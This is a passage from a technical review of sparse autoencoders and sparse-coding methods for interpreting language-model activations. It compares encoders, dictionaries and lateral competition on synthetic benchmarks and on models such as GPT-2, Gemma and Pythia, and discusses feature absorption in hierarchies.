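O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data built from 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They compared the SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer and can therefore combine several projections of the input.

In the first test, the SAE encoder and the MLP trained directly on the true codes, so the dictionary played no part. With 1,024 hidden units, the MLP ended with an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder's. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In the second test, each method used the true dictionary, and the encoders trained only to reconstruct the data. The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and a search that started from the SAE's codes and improved them for each input scored highest.

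These two tests isolate the encoder because the dictionary was correct. In a third test, the methods had to learn the dictionary too. Sparse coding, which searches for each code during training, beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the atoms. It stayed ahead at nearly all the sizes tested, especially where recovery is theoretically possible. Its lead shrank when a few features were common and most were rare, as is probably true in language models. The SAEs were also basic, and O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work.

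### Are the features more interpretable?

A more accurate code helps researchers only if it leads to features they can understand. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether it does on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, using 406 million tokens of web text. They trained an SAE, LCA with 100 inference steps per batch, and an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units. Each method learned 16,896 atoms for the 768-dimensional activation vectors at layer 9.

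They then picked 500 features at random from each method. For each feature, GPT-4o received the ten tokens that activated it most and the output tokens it made more or less likely, and wrote an explanation of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score in the table measures the accuracy of these predictions.

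| Method | Reconstruction error | L0 | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

LCA's features were no more interpretable than the SAE's, which counts against the idea that competition alone makes features easier to understand. But the experiment is a weak test of LCA, and O'Neill and colleagues think suboptimal training probably lowered its score. The threshold in Rozell's LCA produces coefficients of exactly zero, but this experiment produced none, so they ignored values below 0.00001 when calculating L0. By that count, LCA used about half as many atoms as the SAE, so the two methods weren't equally sparse. GPT-4o also based its explanations on each feature's strongest activations, whereas competition should help most with the weak, false activations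 that overlapping atoms cause.

The MLP's result is more informative because the MLP differed from the SAE only in its encoder. It reconstructed the vectors better with fewer active atoms, and its features were much easier to explain. Bricken and colleagues had worried that stronger methods might find features that the network cannot use. The MLP's score shows that a stronger encoder can find features with clear explanations, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them. O'Neill and colleagues say the reason for the MLP's advantage still needs investigation.

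### New combinations of features

An MLP encoder can compute more than a standard one, but it still learns from the combinations of features in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested encoders on combinations withheld from training. In their smallest example, three features share two dimensions. The training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

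An SAE with an extra encoder layer of 256 units recovered the training combinations almost perfectly. But when given vectors made from features 1 and 3, a pair that never appeared together in training, it always returned one of the training combinations, while sparse coding recovered the new pair. Once the dictionary is fixed, the code FISTA finds depends only on the input, the dictionary and λ, so the training combinations can affect it only through the dictionary.

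The larger experiments used up to 10,000 features and random dictionaries, and gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in training and from the second half in the test. A simple classifier predicted from the code whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. If a code mixes feature 1 with the features that were active alongside it in training, the classifier can do well in training and still fail the test.

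Barin-Pacela and colleagues first ran FISTA with the true dictionary, a setup they call the oracle. At every size from 50 to 10,000 features, its accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 and its MCC was at least 0.83. New combinations therefore cause little difficulty for a method that has the right dictionary.

They then used FISTA to learn a dictionary as well. With up to 500 features, this learned sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activation vectors. With more features, it did worse than the probe. Its MCC fell about as much on familiar combinations as on new ones, which suggests that the problem was bad atoms rather than new combinations. The SAEs' codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activation vectors at any size.

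More training data didn't bring the SAEs up to the level of sparse coding. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the MCC of learned sparse coding rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 samples. JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

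An SAE trains its encoder and dictionary together, so either could cause a low score. To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and computed the codes with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. All three methods reached roughly the same MCC, between 0.15 and 0.4. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked.

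The result depends somewhat on λ. With 5,000 features, the best λ raised the MCC on a frozen dictionary from about 0.25 to 0.4. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 0.95.

The frozen atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions they matched best. The atoms' lengths were already correct, and adjusting them made no difference. Learned sparse coding also failed to find the right directions at this size.

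The SAE encoders also activated mostly the wrong atoms. When 10 of the 5,000 features were active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, of which roughly one was correct. A JumpReLU SAE activated about 300, of which one or two were correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number of atoms, but only 3% of them were correct.

The TopK SAE was an exception with 100 features, where its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. When FISTA used this dictionary without further training, its codes for new combinations had an MCC of 0.87. In the separate experiment on training data, also with 100 features, the MCC of the TopK SAE's own codes never got much above 0.45. This suggests that the encoder was the weaker part here and that replacing it recovered most of the loss. Five rounds of dictionary learning then raised the MCC to 0.94, which took about 50 rounds from a random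 start. With 5,000 features or more, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer gave an advantage.

In the study's abstract on the conference proceedings website, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame amortisation for the SAEs' failures and report that FISTA helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the full paper, they instead conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The measurements support this conclusion for large numbers of features, where most of the gap remained even with the best λ. The abstract's claim fits the results for the TopK SAE with 100 features.

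### Better codes from the same dictionary

Other experiments have found clear benefits from replacing the encoder alone. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tests a TopK SAE whose atoms each have only a few nonzero entries, in fixed random positions, which saves a lot of memory. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) after training, while keeping the dictionary fixed, lowered reconstruction error by 15% to 25% on Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

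The paper also measures how well two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, predict text when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector at layer 12. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as with the original vector, and 0 means it predicts no better than with a vector of zeros. All the codes in the table use 64 atoms.

| Dictionary | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, OMP | Llama, encoder | Llama, OMP |
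|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nonzero entries per atom | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 102 nonzero entries per atom | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| All 2,048 entries (standard SAE) | 0.983 | – | 0.958 | – |

Applying OMP to the SAE with 7 entries per atom closed about 80% of the gap that separated it from the SAE with 102 entries when both used their own encoders. OMP recovered 47% of the performance lost relative to the standard SAE in Qwen, but only 34% in Llama. Better inference therefore made up for much of the loss from compression, but restricting the atoms caused some loss that no code could remove.

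The gains from OMP may be smaller for ordinary SAEs. Like MP-SAE, an expander SAE ties its weights, so training cannot adjust the encoder separately to reduce interference. Standard SAEs with the same number of learned decoder values as the expander SAEs gained only 0.003 to 0.007 from OMP. But these had only 240 or 816 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, so their atoms did not have to overlap as much. OMP is also slower, processing about 13,000 tokens per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 1.8 million for the encoder.

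These results are compatible with the frozen-dictionary test because the two studies measured different things. OMP and FISTA search for a sparse code that reconstructs the input from the atoms they are given. A better search therefore usually improves the reconstruction even if the atoms are wrong, but recovering the true features also requires the right atoms.

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the learned ones are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, 1) contains both true atoms with coefficient 1. If an encoder gives each learned atom a coefficient of 0.5, the reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7). A perfect search raises both coefficients to about 0.71 and removes the error. But each learned atom is still a mixture of the two true ones, so neither coefficient measures the strength of a true feature.

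Results from language models mostly fit this explanation. Vafaii and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, who refined the codes of trained SAEs with extra ISTA steps. Reconstructions improved, but probing scores hardly changed for BatchTopK SAEs, a TopK variant that shares its budget of active atoms across many inputs. Computing the codes entirely with ISTA did some harm. It increased feature splitting, in which several atoms divide up one concept, in TopK SAEs for Gemma, and it increased the number of atoms that were never active in standard SAEs for Pythia.

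Sun and colleagues also found that, beyond reconstruction, partly or fully iterative inference on Pythia-160M made the probes more selective for their target concepts and generally made interventions on the features work better. The atoms in that model may have been good enough for better codes to help, as in the TopK SAE with 100 features, but nobody can check this without knowing the true features. For the same reason, a better reconstruction from OMP or ISTA isn't evidence that the list of active features is more accurate.

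Sun and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less compute. Their LocA-SAE divides a one-pass encoder into groups. On Gemma, it had no permanently inactive atoms but scored lower than a standard SAE on the same probes.

### Learned sparse coding on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared complete methods, each with its own dictionary, on real language models. They trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. For Gemma-2-2B they used layer 12, dictionaries of 16,384 atoms and a TopK SAE. For Pythia-70M they used layer 4 and 2,048 atoms. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three training runs.

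| Model | Learned sparse coding | SAE | Raw activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

On Gemma, learned sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. The average lead was 1.16 points, many times the standard errors, which were at most 0.06. Learned sparse coding led the raw vectors by only 0.17 points overall and was ahead on six of the eight datasets. The TopK SAE beat the raw vectors on one dataset, by 0.07 points. On Pythia, the lead of learned sparse coding was about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of an advantage.

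High accuracy on such tasks doesn't require correct features. In the synthetic experiment with 10,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear readouts to estimate every feature, and these readouts had an MCC of only 0.07. Yet the best of them ranked about 93% of pairs correctly when each pair had one case in which feature 1 was strong and one in which it wasn't. The text datasets also don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether sparse coding handles new combinations better in a language model.

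Learned sparse coding differed from the SAE in both its dictionary and its inference, so its lead on Gemma could come from better atoms, better codes or both. Running FISTA with the TopK SAE's dictionary on the same eight datasets would help separate the two effects.

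## Does competition during training produce a better dictionary?

Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE does not change its atoms, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that with thousands of features those atoms were the main problem. Competition during training could improve the atoms, because the code for each input determines how training updates them.

### How a false activation moves an atom

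The basic learning step changes each atom by the residual times the atom's coefficient. Take φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose both already match true features. The input is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present, but a one-pass encoder gives φ₁ a coefficient of 0.5 and φ₃ a coefficient of 0.3. The reconstruction is (0.74, 0.18) and the residual is (0.26, −0.18), so the step for φ₃ is proportional to

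0.3 × (0.26, −0.18) = (0.078, −0.054)

This pulls φ₃ towards φ₁. After one full step and rescaling, φ₃ is (0.85, 0.53), and its overlap with φ₁ has risen from 0.80 to 0.85. A correct atom has moved towards an input that doesn't contain its feature, and the larger overlap increases the interference on the next such input. LCA with λ = 0.1 would give φ₁ a coefficient of 0.9 and φ₃ a coefficient of zero, so φ₃ wouldn't move.

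Inputs that do contain φ₃ pull it back, so the long-run effect depends on the whole dataset. If we hold the codes fixed, the dictionary with the smallest squared error is the least-squares solution

Φ* = ⟨xzᵀ⟩⟨zzᵀ⟩⁻¹

where the angle brackets average over inputs. With correct codes and no noise, Φ* is the true dictionary. Now suppose the encoder always makes the mistake above on φ₁ but codes φ₃ correctly. The least-squares solution keeps φ₃ and replaces φ₁ with 2φ₁ − 0.6φ₃ = (1.52, −0.36), which points 13° away from the true direction. Both reconstructions are now perfect, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to correct either the atom or the code.

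An SAE trains its encoder along with its dictionary, which could correct the codes in a case with two atoms in two dimensions. With more atoms than dimensions, no one-pass encoder gets every code right, and training can adjust the dictionary to the remaining errors.

### BeFOND: inference with on/off features

BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' method, has no encoder and computes every code by lateral competition, both during and after training. It treats each feature as either present or absent, and the length of a feature's atom sets how much the feature contributes when present. The code is a list of probabilities, where rᵢ is the probability that feature i is present. BeFOND stores each probability as log-odds, uᵢ = log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)), which start at a prior value u₀. A rare feature has a strongly negative prior value, so it needs more evidence to reach a high probability.

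Inference minimises a quantity called the variational free energy. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on r, it is

F = ½(x − Φr)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − Φr) + ½ Σᵢ Wᵢᵢrᵢ(1 − rᵢ) + β Σᵢ KLᵢ

Here Σ without a subscript is the matrix of noise variances, and W = ΦᵀΣ⁻¹Φ contains the overlaps between atoms, measured relative to the noise. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes uncertainty, and is highest at a probability of ½ and zero at 0 and 1. KLᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probability of feature i has moved from its prior, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. When β = 1 and the prior is fixed, lowering F brings the probabilities closer to the exact posterior under the model.

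The resulting update is

du/dt = ΦᵀΣ⁻¹x − Wr − ½diag(W)(1 − 2r) − β(u − u₀)

For a single feature, the two terms that contain its own probability cancel, which leaves

duᵢ/dt = φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½Wᵢᵢ − Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ Wᵢⱼrⱼ − β(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ)

This has the same drive, competition and leak as LCA, except that the leak pulls towards the prior value instead of zero. The term ½Wᵢᵢ works like a threshold, because adding an atom to an empty code reduces the squared error only if the atom's inner product with the input exceeds half its squared length.

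This example uses the three-atom dictionary from earlier, with φ₂ = (0, 1), and φ₃ as the input. The noise variance is 0.1, every prior probability is 0.1, and β = 1. Without the competition term, the probabilities settle at 0.69 for φ₁, 0.23 for φ₂ and 0.94 for φ₃. With the term, φ₃ stays at 0.94 and the other two fall to about 0.001. But because these atoms are strong relative to the noise, the same equations can settle with φ₁ active and φ₃ inactive from different starting values.

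The version used in the experiments also replaces the prior with the latest probabilities after each step. The original prior therefore loses influence, while the same input counts as evidence each time. As Vafaii and colleagues point out, this is no longer ordinary Bayesian updating on one observation. A final value of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the feature is present. Vafaii and colleagues count features above 0.5 as active.

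### A learning rule for rare features

Even with correct codes, ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly. An atom changes only when its feature is active, so if an isolated feature is active on a fraction ρ of inputs, its atom's error shrinks as e^(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate. Gradient descent therefore learns a feature active on 40% of inputs 800 times faster than one active on 0.05%.

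BeFOND corrects for this with the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter changes the data the model predicts. Changing a rarely used atom affects few predictions, so the rule allows it a larger step:

dΦ/dt = η(⟨xrᵀ⟩ − ΦE)E_p⁻¹

The table E records how often features are active, alone and together, according to the inferred codes, and E_p records the same quantities according to the prior. If the two tables are equal, the rule reduces to

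dΦ/dt = η(Φ* − Φ)

Every atom then moves straight towards the least-squares solution at the same rate, whether its feature is rare or common. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a single update with the codes held fixed. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, but they find that this removes only part of the imbalance in a simplified setting with known codes. For the two frequencies above, the slowest direction would still learn at least 28 times more slowly than the fastest.

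The Fisher-scaled rule doesn't provide more examples of rare features. A feature active on 0.05% of inputs appears about once in a batch of 2,048, so a larger step also amplifies the noise in that one example. Φ* also depends on the codes, so if an encoder keeps making the mistake from the two-atom example, the rule reaches the tilted atom sooner.

### Testing the two parts on synthetic data

Researchers need data with known features to separate the effects of competition from those of the learning rule. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark that is much larger and more realistic than earlier toy data. Its standard version has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features range from common to very rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general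 parent is.

The benchmark is deliberately a best case, since every feature is a direction and the activation vectors are sums of these directions. Still, the best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of only about 0.88 at detecting true features. Matryoshka SAEs also train nested parts of their dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activation vectors contained information that the SAE's codes did not capture.

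Vafaii and colleagues varied the overlap between features by changing the number of dimensions. With 4,096 learned atoms, reducing the dimensions from 768 to 384 lowered BatchTopK's MCC from 0.73 to 0.62, but BeFOND's only from 0.81 to 0.80.

They then removed the competition between atoms from BeFOND and kept the learning rule. In 256 dimensions, where overlap is greatest, the MCC was 0.28 without competition and 0.69 with suppression restored. When atoms could only excite one another, almost the whole dictionary became active and the MCC stayed at 0.28. Since MCC here compares atoms rather than codes, this is direct evidence that competition during inference can improve the learned dictionary. But each version was trained only once, and all used the same settings, so the version without competition might have done better with settings chosen for it.

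A second experiment changed the learning rule. One variant kept BeFOND's form of inference but trained the dictionary with ordinary gradients. The researchers tuned each variant separately, but this one still had a lower MCC after 100,000 updates than full BeFOND had after 1,000.

The next table comes from the largest synthetic test, which used 16,384 atoms, one for each true feature. The mean-field baseline computes its codes iteratively and also accounts for other active features, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. The retuned SAEs have better sparsity settings and extra steps to prevent or revive inactive atoms.

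| Method | MCC | F1 | F1 for the rarest quarter | Inactive atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| MP-SAE | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | under 1 |

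Retuning alone raised BatchTopK's MCC by 0.28, more than three times its remaining gap to BeFOND. The best one-pass dictionary came within 0.04 of BeFOND's MCC, but BeFOND's lead in F1 was much larger, at 0.12. On this benchmark, a well-tuned one-pass SAE can learn atoms nearly as good as BeFOND's, but it is considerably worse at detecting when their features are active.

The data also suit BeFOND's assumption that features are on or off. When a feature is active in SynthSAEBench, its strength averages between 4 and 5 and typically varies by only about 0.5. The benchmark can make a child feature's strength follow its parent's, which adds variation, but Vafaii and colleagues turned this option off. Features whose strength varies widely would be a harder test.

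### Results on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND and three baselines on activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 524,288 atoms. It also includes results for Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, which Google trained on 8 billion tokens. RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of its cause and isolation scores.

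| Method | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 |

BeFOND's leads of 0.015 in single-feature probing and 0.079 in RAVEL are too large to be noise in the tests. Chanin, who also coauthored the BeFOND paper, found that the threshold for a reliable difference is 0.004 for both single-feature probing and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Probing, where BeFOND's lead is smaller, is the better-validated test because its scores rose with MCC on synthetic SAEs. Nobody can check RAVEL this way because it requires intervening on a real language model.

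BeFOND's lead in probing also depends on dictionary size. With 16,384 atoms, BeFOND scored 0.771 and Matryoshka 0.768, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. BeFOND improved steadily as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass SAEs gained less than 0.01. On RAVEL, BeFOND had a clear lead at every size. Longer inference generally raised the RAVEL score, but probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps.

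The most informative comparison is with the mean-field baseline, which ran 20 rounds of inference on every input and still scored below both one-pass SAEs on every measure in the table. Its single-feature probing was worse at the largest dictionary size than at 16,384 atoms. Iterative inference is therefore not enough to produce a better dictionary.

BeFOND's learning rule is the obvious candidate to explain its lead over the baseline, and the synthetic results support this. But the two methods also differ in other ways. The mean-field runs needed safeguards against unstable training, including skipping up to about a fifth of recent batches, and their RAVEL scores at the largest size varied far more between runs than those of any other method. The researchers tested BeFOND without competition only on synthetic data, so the Gemma results don't show how much of its lead came from competition.

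### How far do the Gemma results reach?

Fifty million tokens is a short training run for half a million atoms, and BeFOND's learning rule is designed to speed up learning, so the one-pass SAEs might catch up with more data. Gemma Scope had 160 times as much data and still scored lower, which is some evidence against this. But Gemma Scope's RAVEL score at this size rises from 0.61 to 0.76 as L0 goes from 22 to 227, and the BatchTopK SAE in the table had a target L0 of 800, so a comparison at equal L0 would be more convincing.

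BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-feature probing score after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used for Gemma Scope. Much of that reduction isn't specific to competition, since BatchTopK came within 0.001 of the same score after 50 million tokens. This test therefore required far fewer than 8 billion tokens.

The methods trained for this comparison used whitened activation vectors, rescaled so that every direction varies equally. Which atoms compete depends partly on this rescaling. Suppose the first of two uncorrelated dimensions varies ten times as much as the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they would suppress each other strongly. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular and don't compete. BeFOND and the baselines trained alongside it used the same whitening, so it doesn't make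 that comparison unfair, but BeFOND's lead may not carry over to raw activations. The results also come from one layer of one small model, so they don't show how the method behaves elsewhere.

BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. On eight Nvidia H200 processors with the largest dictionary, BeFOND took 989 seconds per million tokens, compared with 70 for BatchTopK and 78 for the mean-field baseline. At those rates, BeFOND takes about 99 minutes to train on its first 6 million tokens, while BatchTopK trains on all 50 million in 58. The mean-field baseline's speed suggests that most of BeFOND's extra time is spent on its learning rule and prior updates rather than repeated inference, although the two programs used different software.

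### An encoder with one round of competition

A single correction can also add some competition to a one-pass encoder. Learned ISTA (LISTA), which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun published in 2010, turns a few ISTA updates into neural network layers and trains them to approximate the code that ISTA would reach after many updates.

In 2026, a researcher who helped create SynthSAEBench asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve SAE scores on the benchmark. Claude repeatedly proposed a change, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. It reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, which is about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

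Claude had found the LISTA paper on its own and turned the algorithm into an SAE encoder. The encoder first computes an ordinary one-pass code and the reconstruction x̂. It then adjusts the code by

0.3 × W_E(x − x̂)

where W_E is the encoder's matrix. This is nearly one step of ISTA, with learned weights in place of the atoms, so active atoms can now suppress others that overlap with them. The new encoder accounted for a few percentage points of the improvement. The rest came from other changes, such as starting training with more active atoms and gradually reducing their number.

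One correction worked best, and with more than three, the SAE reconstructed the data better but matched the true features less closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar problem in MP-SAE. As the overlap between features increased, its reconstructions improved but its MCC and F1 fell. A stronger encoder can find combinations of wrong atoms that fit an input well, and training then adapts the atoms to those combinations.

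Better codes could not have raised the MCC much further. The benchmark's standard test has 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, and even a dictionary trained directly on the true feature activations reached an MCC of only about 0.87. The features without atoms still contribute to the activation vectors, and the least-squares solution assigns part of their contribution to the atoms that tend to be active at the same time as them. This error arises even when every code is correct, so competition cannot prevent it.

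Another researcher's Claude agents improved detection without changing any atoms, reaching an F1 of 0.989 with a step that runs after training. The step keeps an active atom only if the atom's match with what the other active atoms leave unexplained exceeds a threshold. An atom must meet the same condition to stay active in LCA.

Both efforts selected changes by their scores on a single synthetic dataset, so some of the gains may be specific to it. Nobody has shown that the gains transfer to language models, where the LISTA encoder seemed to fail with a weight of 0.3. With smaller weights, its effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

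### Dictionaries made of sampled activations

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) never changes an atom after adding it to the dictionary, so false activations can't pull it off course. The method uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each activation vector in a sample from the atoms collected so far. If the error is above a threshold, the vector becomes a new atom. According to *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), ITDA grew out of an earlier method that kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search.

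Building a dictionary this way takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it practical for Llama-3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The dictionaries also make models easier to compare, and they did better than several established methods on a benchmark of model similarity. However, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reports some loss of performance compared with SAEs.

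An activation vector usually contains several features at once, so an atom copied from one is likely to be a mixture. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first vector in the sample is the mixture (0.8, 0.6), which becomes the first atom. If (1, 0) comes next, the first atom leaves 36% of the squared length of (1, 0) unexplained. This is above a threshold of 20%, so ITDA adds (1, 0) as the second atom. When (0, 1) follows, two picks of matching pursuit leave 41% unexplained, so it becomes the third atom. The dictionary now contains both true features and the mixture. These are the same three atoms as in the earlier examples, so matching pursuit still picks the mixture first for the input (1, 1).

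## Does competition handle features that come in hierarchies?

Some features are active only when another feature is. Every dog is an animal, so a feature for "dog" should never be active without the more general feature for "animal". The general feature is the parent and the specific one is its child. An accurate dictionary would have an atom for each and activate both on a sentence about dogs. In SAEs, however, the animal atom often responds to cats and horses but not to dogs, because the dog atom also represents "animal". Researchers call this feature absorption. A search for mentions of animals that relied on the animal atom would miss the mentions of dogs.

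### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose the parent direction p (animal) and the child direction c (dog) are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has coefficient 1 when its feature is present. An animal other than a dog gives the activation vector p, and a dog gives p + c. A dictionary could represent these activations with p and c, or with p and a merged atom, m = (p + c)/√2.

| Dictionary | Code for another animal | Code for a dog | L0 for a dog | ‖z‖₁ for a dog |
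|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 × p | 1 × p + 1 × c | 2 | 2 |
| p and m | 1 × p | 1.41 × m | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two atoms and rebuild both vectors exactly, but the second, which has the merged atom, gives a sparser code by both measures. Absorption adds no reconstruction error here because c never occurs alone. To rebuild c by itself, the second dictionary would need a coefficient of −1 for p, which a non-negative code doesn't allow.

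Absorption lowers scores that compare a dictionary with known true features. The merged atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with c, so the second dictionary has an MCC of 0.85. If half the animals in the data are dogs, the animal atom detects only the other half, so its F1 is 0.67.

Lateral competition doesn't prevent absorption and can even cause it. Suppose a dictionary contains p, c and m, and their scores for a dog are 1, 1 and 1.41. With a threshold of λ = 0.1, LCA gives m a coefficient of 1.31, which inhibits p by 0.71 × 1.31 = 0.93. This lowers p's potential to 0.07, below the threshold, and the same happens to c. Matching pursuit picks m first, which leaves no residual. In both methods, explaining away leaves the parent inactive even though it is present.

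A one-pass encoder can learn to do the same. If it scores the animal atom with the weights p − c, the score is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Absorption therefore doesn't require competition, but with competition a merged atom is enough to cause it, without specially trained encoder weights.

### The argument for matching pursuit

MP-SAE was partly a response to this problem. *From Flat to Hierarchical* bases its argument on a property called conditional orthogonality. If each atom belongs to a level of a hierarchy, the dictionary has this property when

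φᵢ · φⱼ = 0 whenever atoms i and j are on different levels

Atoms on the same level may overlap. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that neural networks arrange concepts roughly this way, with parents and children in perpendicular subspaces.

A small example shows how subtraction could help. Let p stand for "animal" and q for "plant", with a dot product of 0.6, and let c stand for "dog", perpendicular to both. If the input is p + 0.5c, the scores are 1 for p, 0.6 for q and 0.5 for c, so a TopK encoder that keeps two atoms would choose "animal" and "plant". MP picks p and subtracts it, which lowers the score of q to zero. The score of c is still 0.5, so MP picks "dog" next.

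Subtracting the parent helps MP find the child by lowering the scores of competing atoms that overlap with the parent. The child's own score doesn't change, because the child is perpendicular to the parent. But this works only if MP picks the parent first, and MP ranks atoms by how well they match the input, not by how general they are. If the dictionary contains the merged atom m, it matches a dog better than p does, so MP picks m first. MP-SAE therefore avoids absorption only if training doesn't produce merged atoms.

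### A tree with twenty features

The clearest evidence for MP-SAE comes from synthetic data with 20 true features in 20 dimensions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts the design from earlier work on Matryoshka SAEs. Eleven features are parents, and three of these have three children each. In each input, exactly one parent is active, either alone or with one of its children, and the average number of active features is 1.36. Each active feature has a strength of about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

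Parents and children were always perpendicular, and the researchers varied the overlap between features on the same level. Without overlap, the standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. These SAEs usually activated the right atoms, but the parent's coefficient was too small whenever a child was active. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, but they learned sibling directions that pointed partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered all the directions and coefficients.

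MP-SAE also recovered everything when the similarity within levels was 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure within levels, though it kept the levels apart better than the other methods. At 0.9 every method did badly, and MP-SAE used a single child atom for each parent instead of three.

The stopping rule may explain much of this success. The other SAEs had to match the true average L0 of 1.36. MP-SAE had no such target, so it could keep picking atoms without penalty until almost nothing was left to reconstruct.

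The effect of a limit on picks can be calculated for one parent and one child whose strengths vary independently, as they do in this dataset. The merged atom combines the two in a fixed ratio, so it rarely fits exactly. The table gives MP-SAE's average squared error on inputs that contain both features.

| Dictionary | After one pick | After two picks |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1.9 | 0 |
| p and m | 0.06 | 0.05 |

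Training should favor the separate atoms when the encoder has two picks, but the merged atom is about thirty times better when it has only one. An encoder for a language model is closer to the one-pick case, because many features compete for a limited number of picks, and a pick saved on one pair can be used to reduce the error elsewhere.

The data also contain no superposition, since there are as many dimensions as features. The experiment shows that MP-SAE can learn a small hierarchy under favourable conditions, but it does not show whether MP-SAE can do so when thousands of features overlap.

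### Digits, photographs and captions

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 atoms and ten picks per image. The atoms with the largest average coefficients looked like whole digits, and MP usually picked them early. The atoms it used most often looked like pen strokes, and it usually picked them later. The one-pass SAEs didn't show this difference; ReLU SAEs mostly used whole digits, and the other types mostly used strokes.

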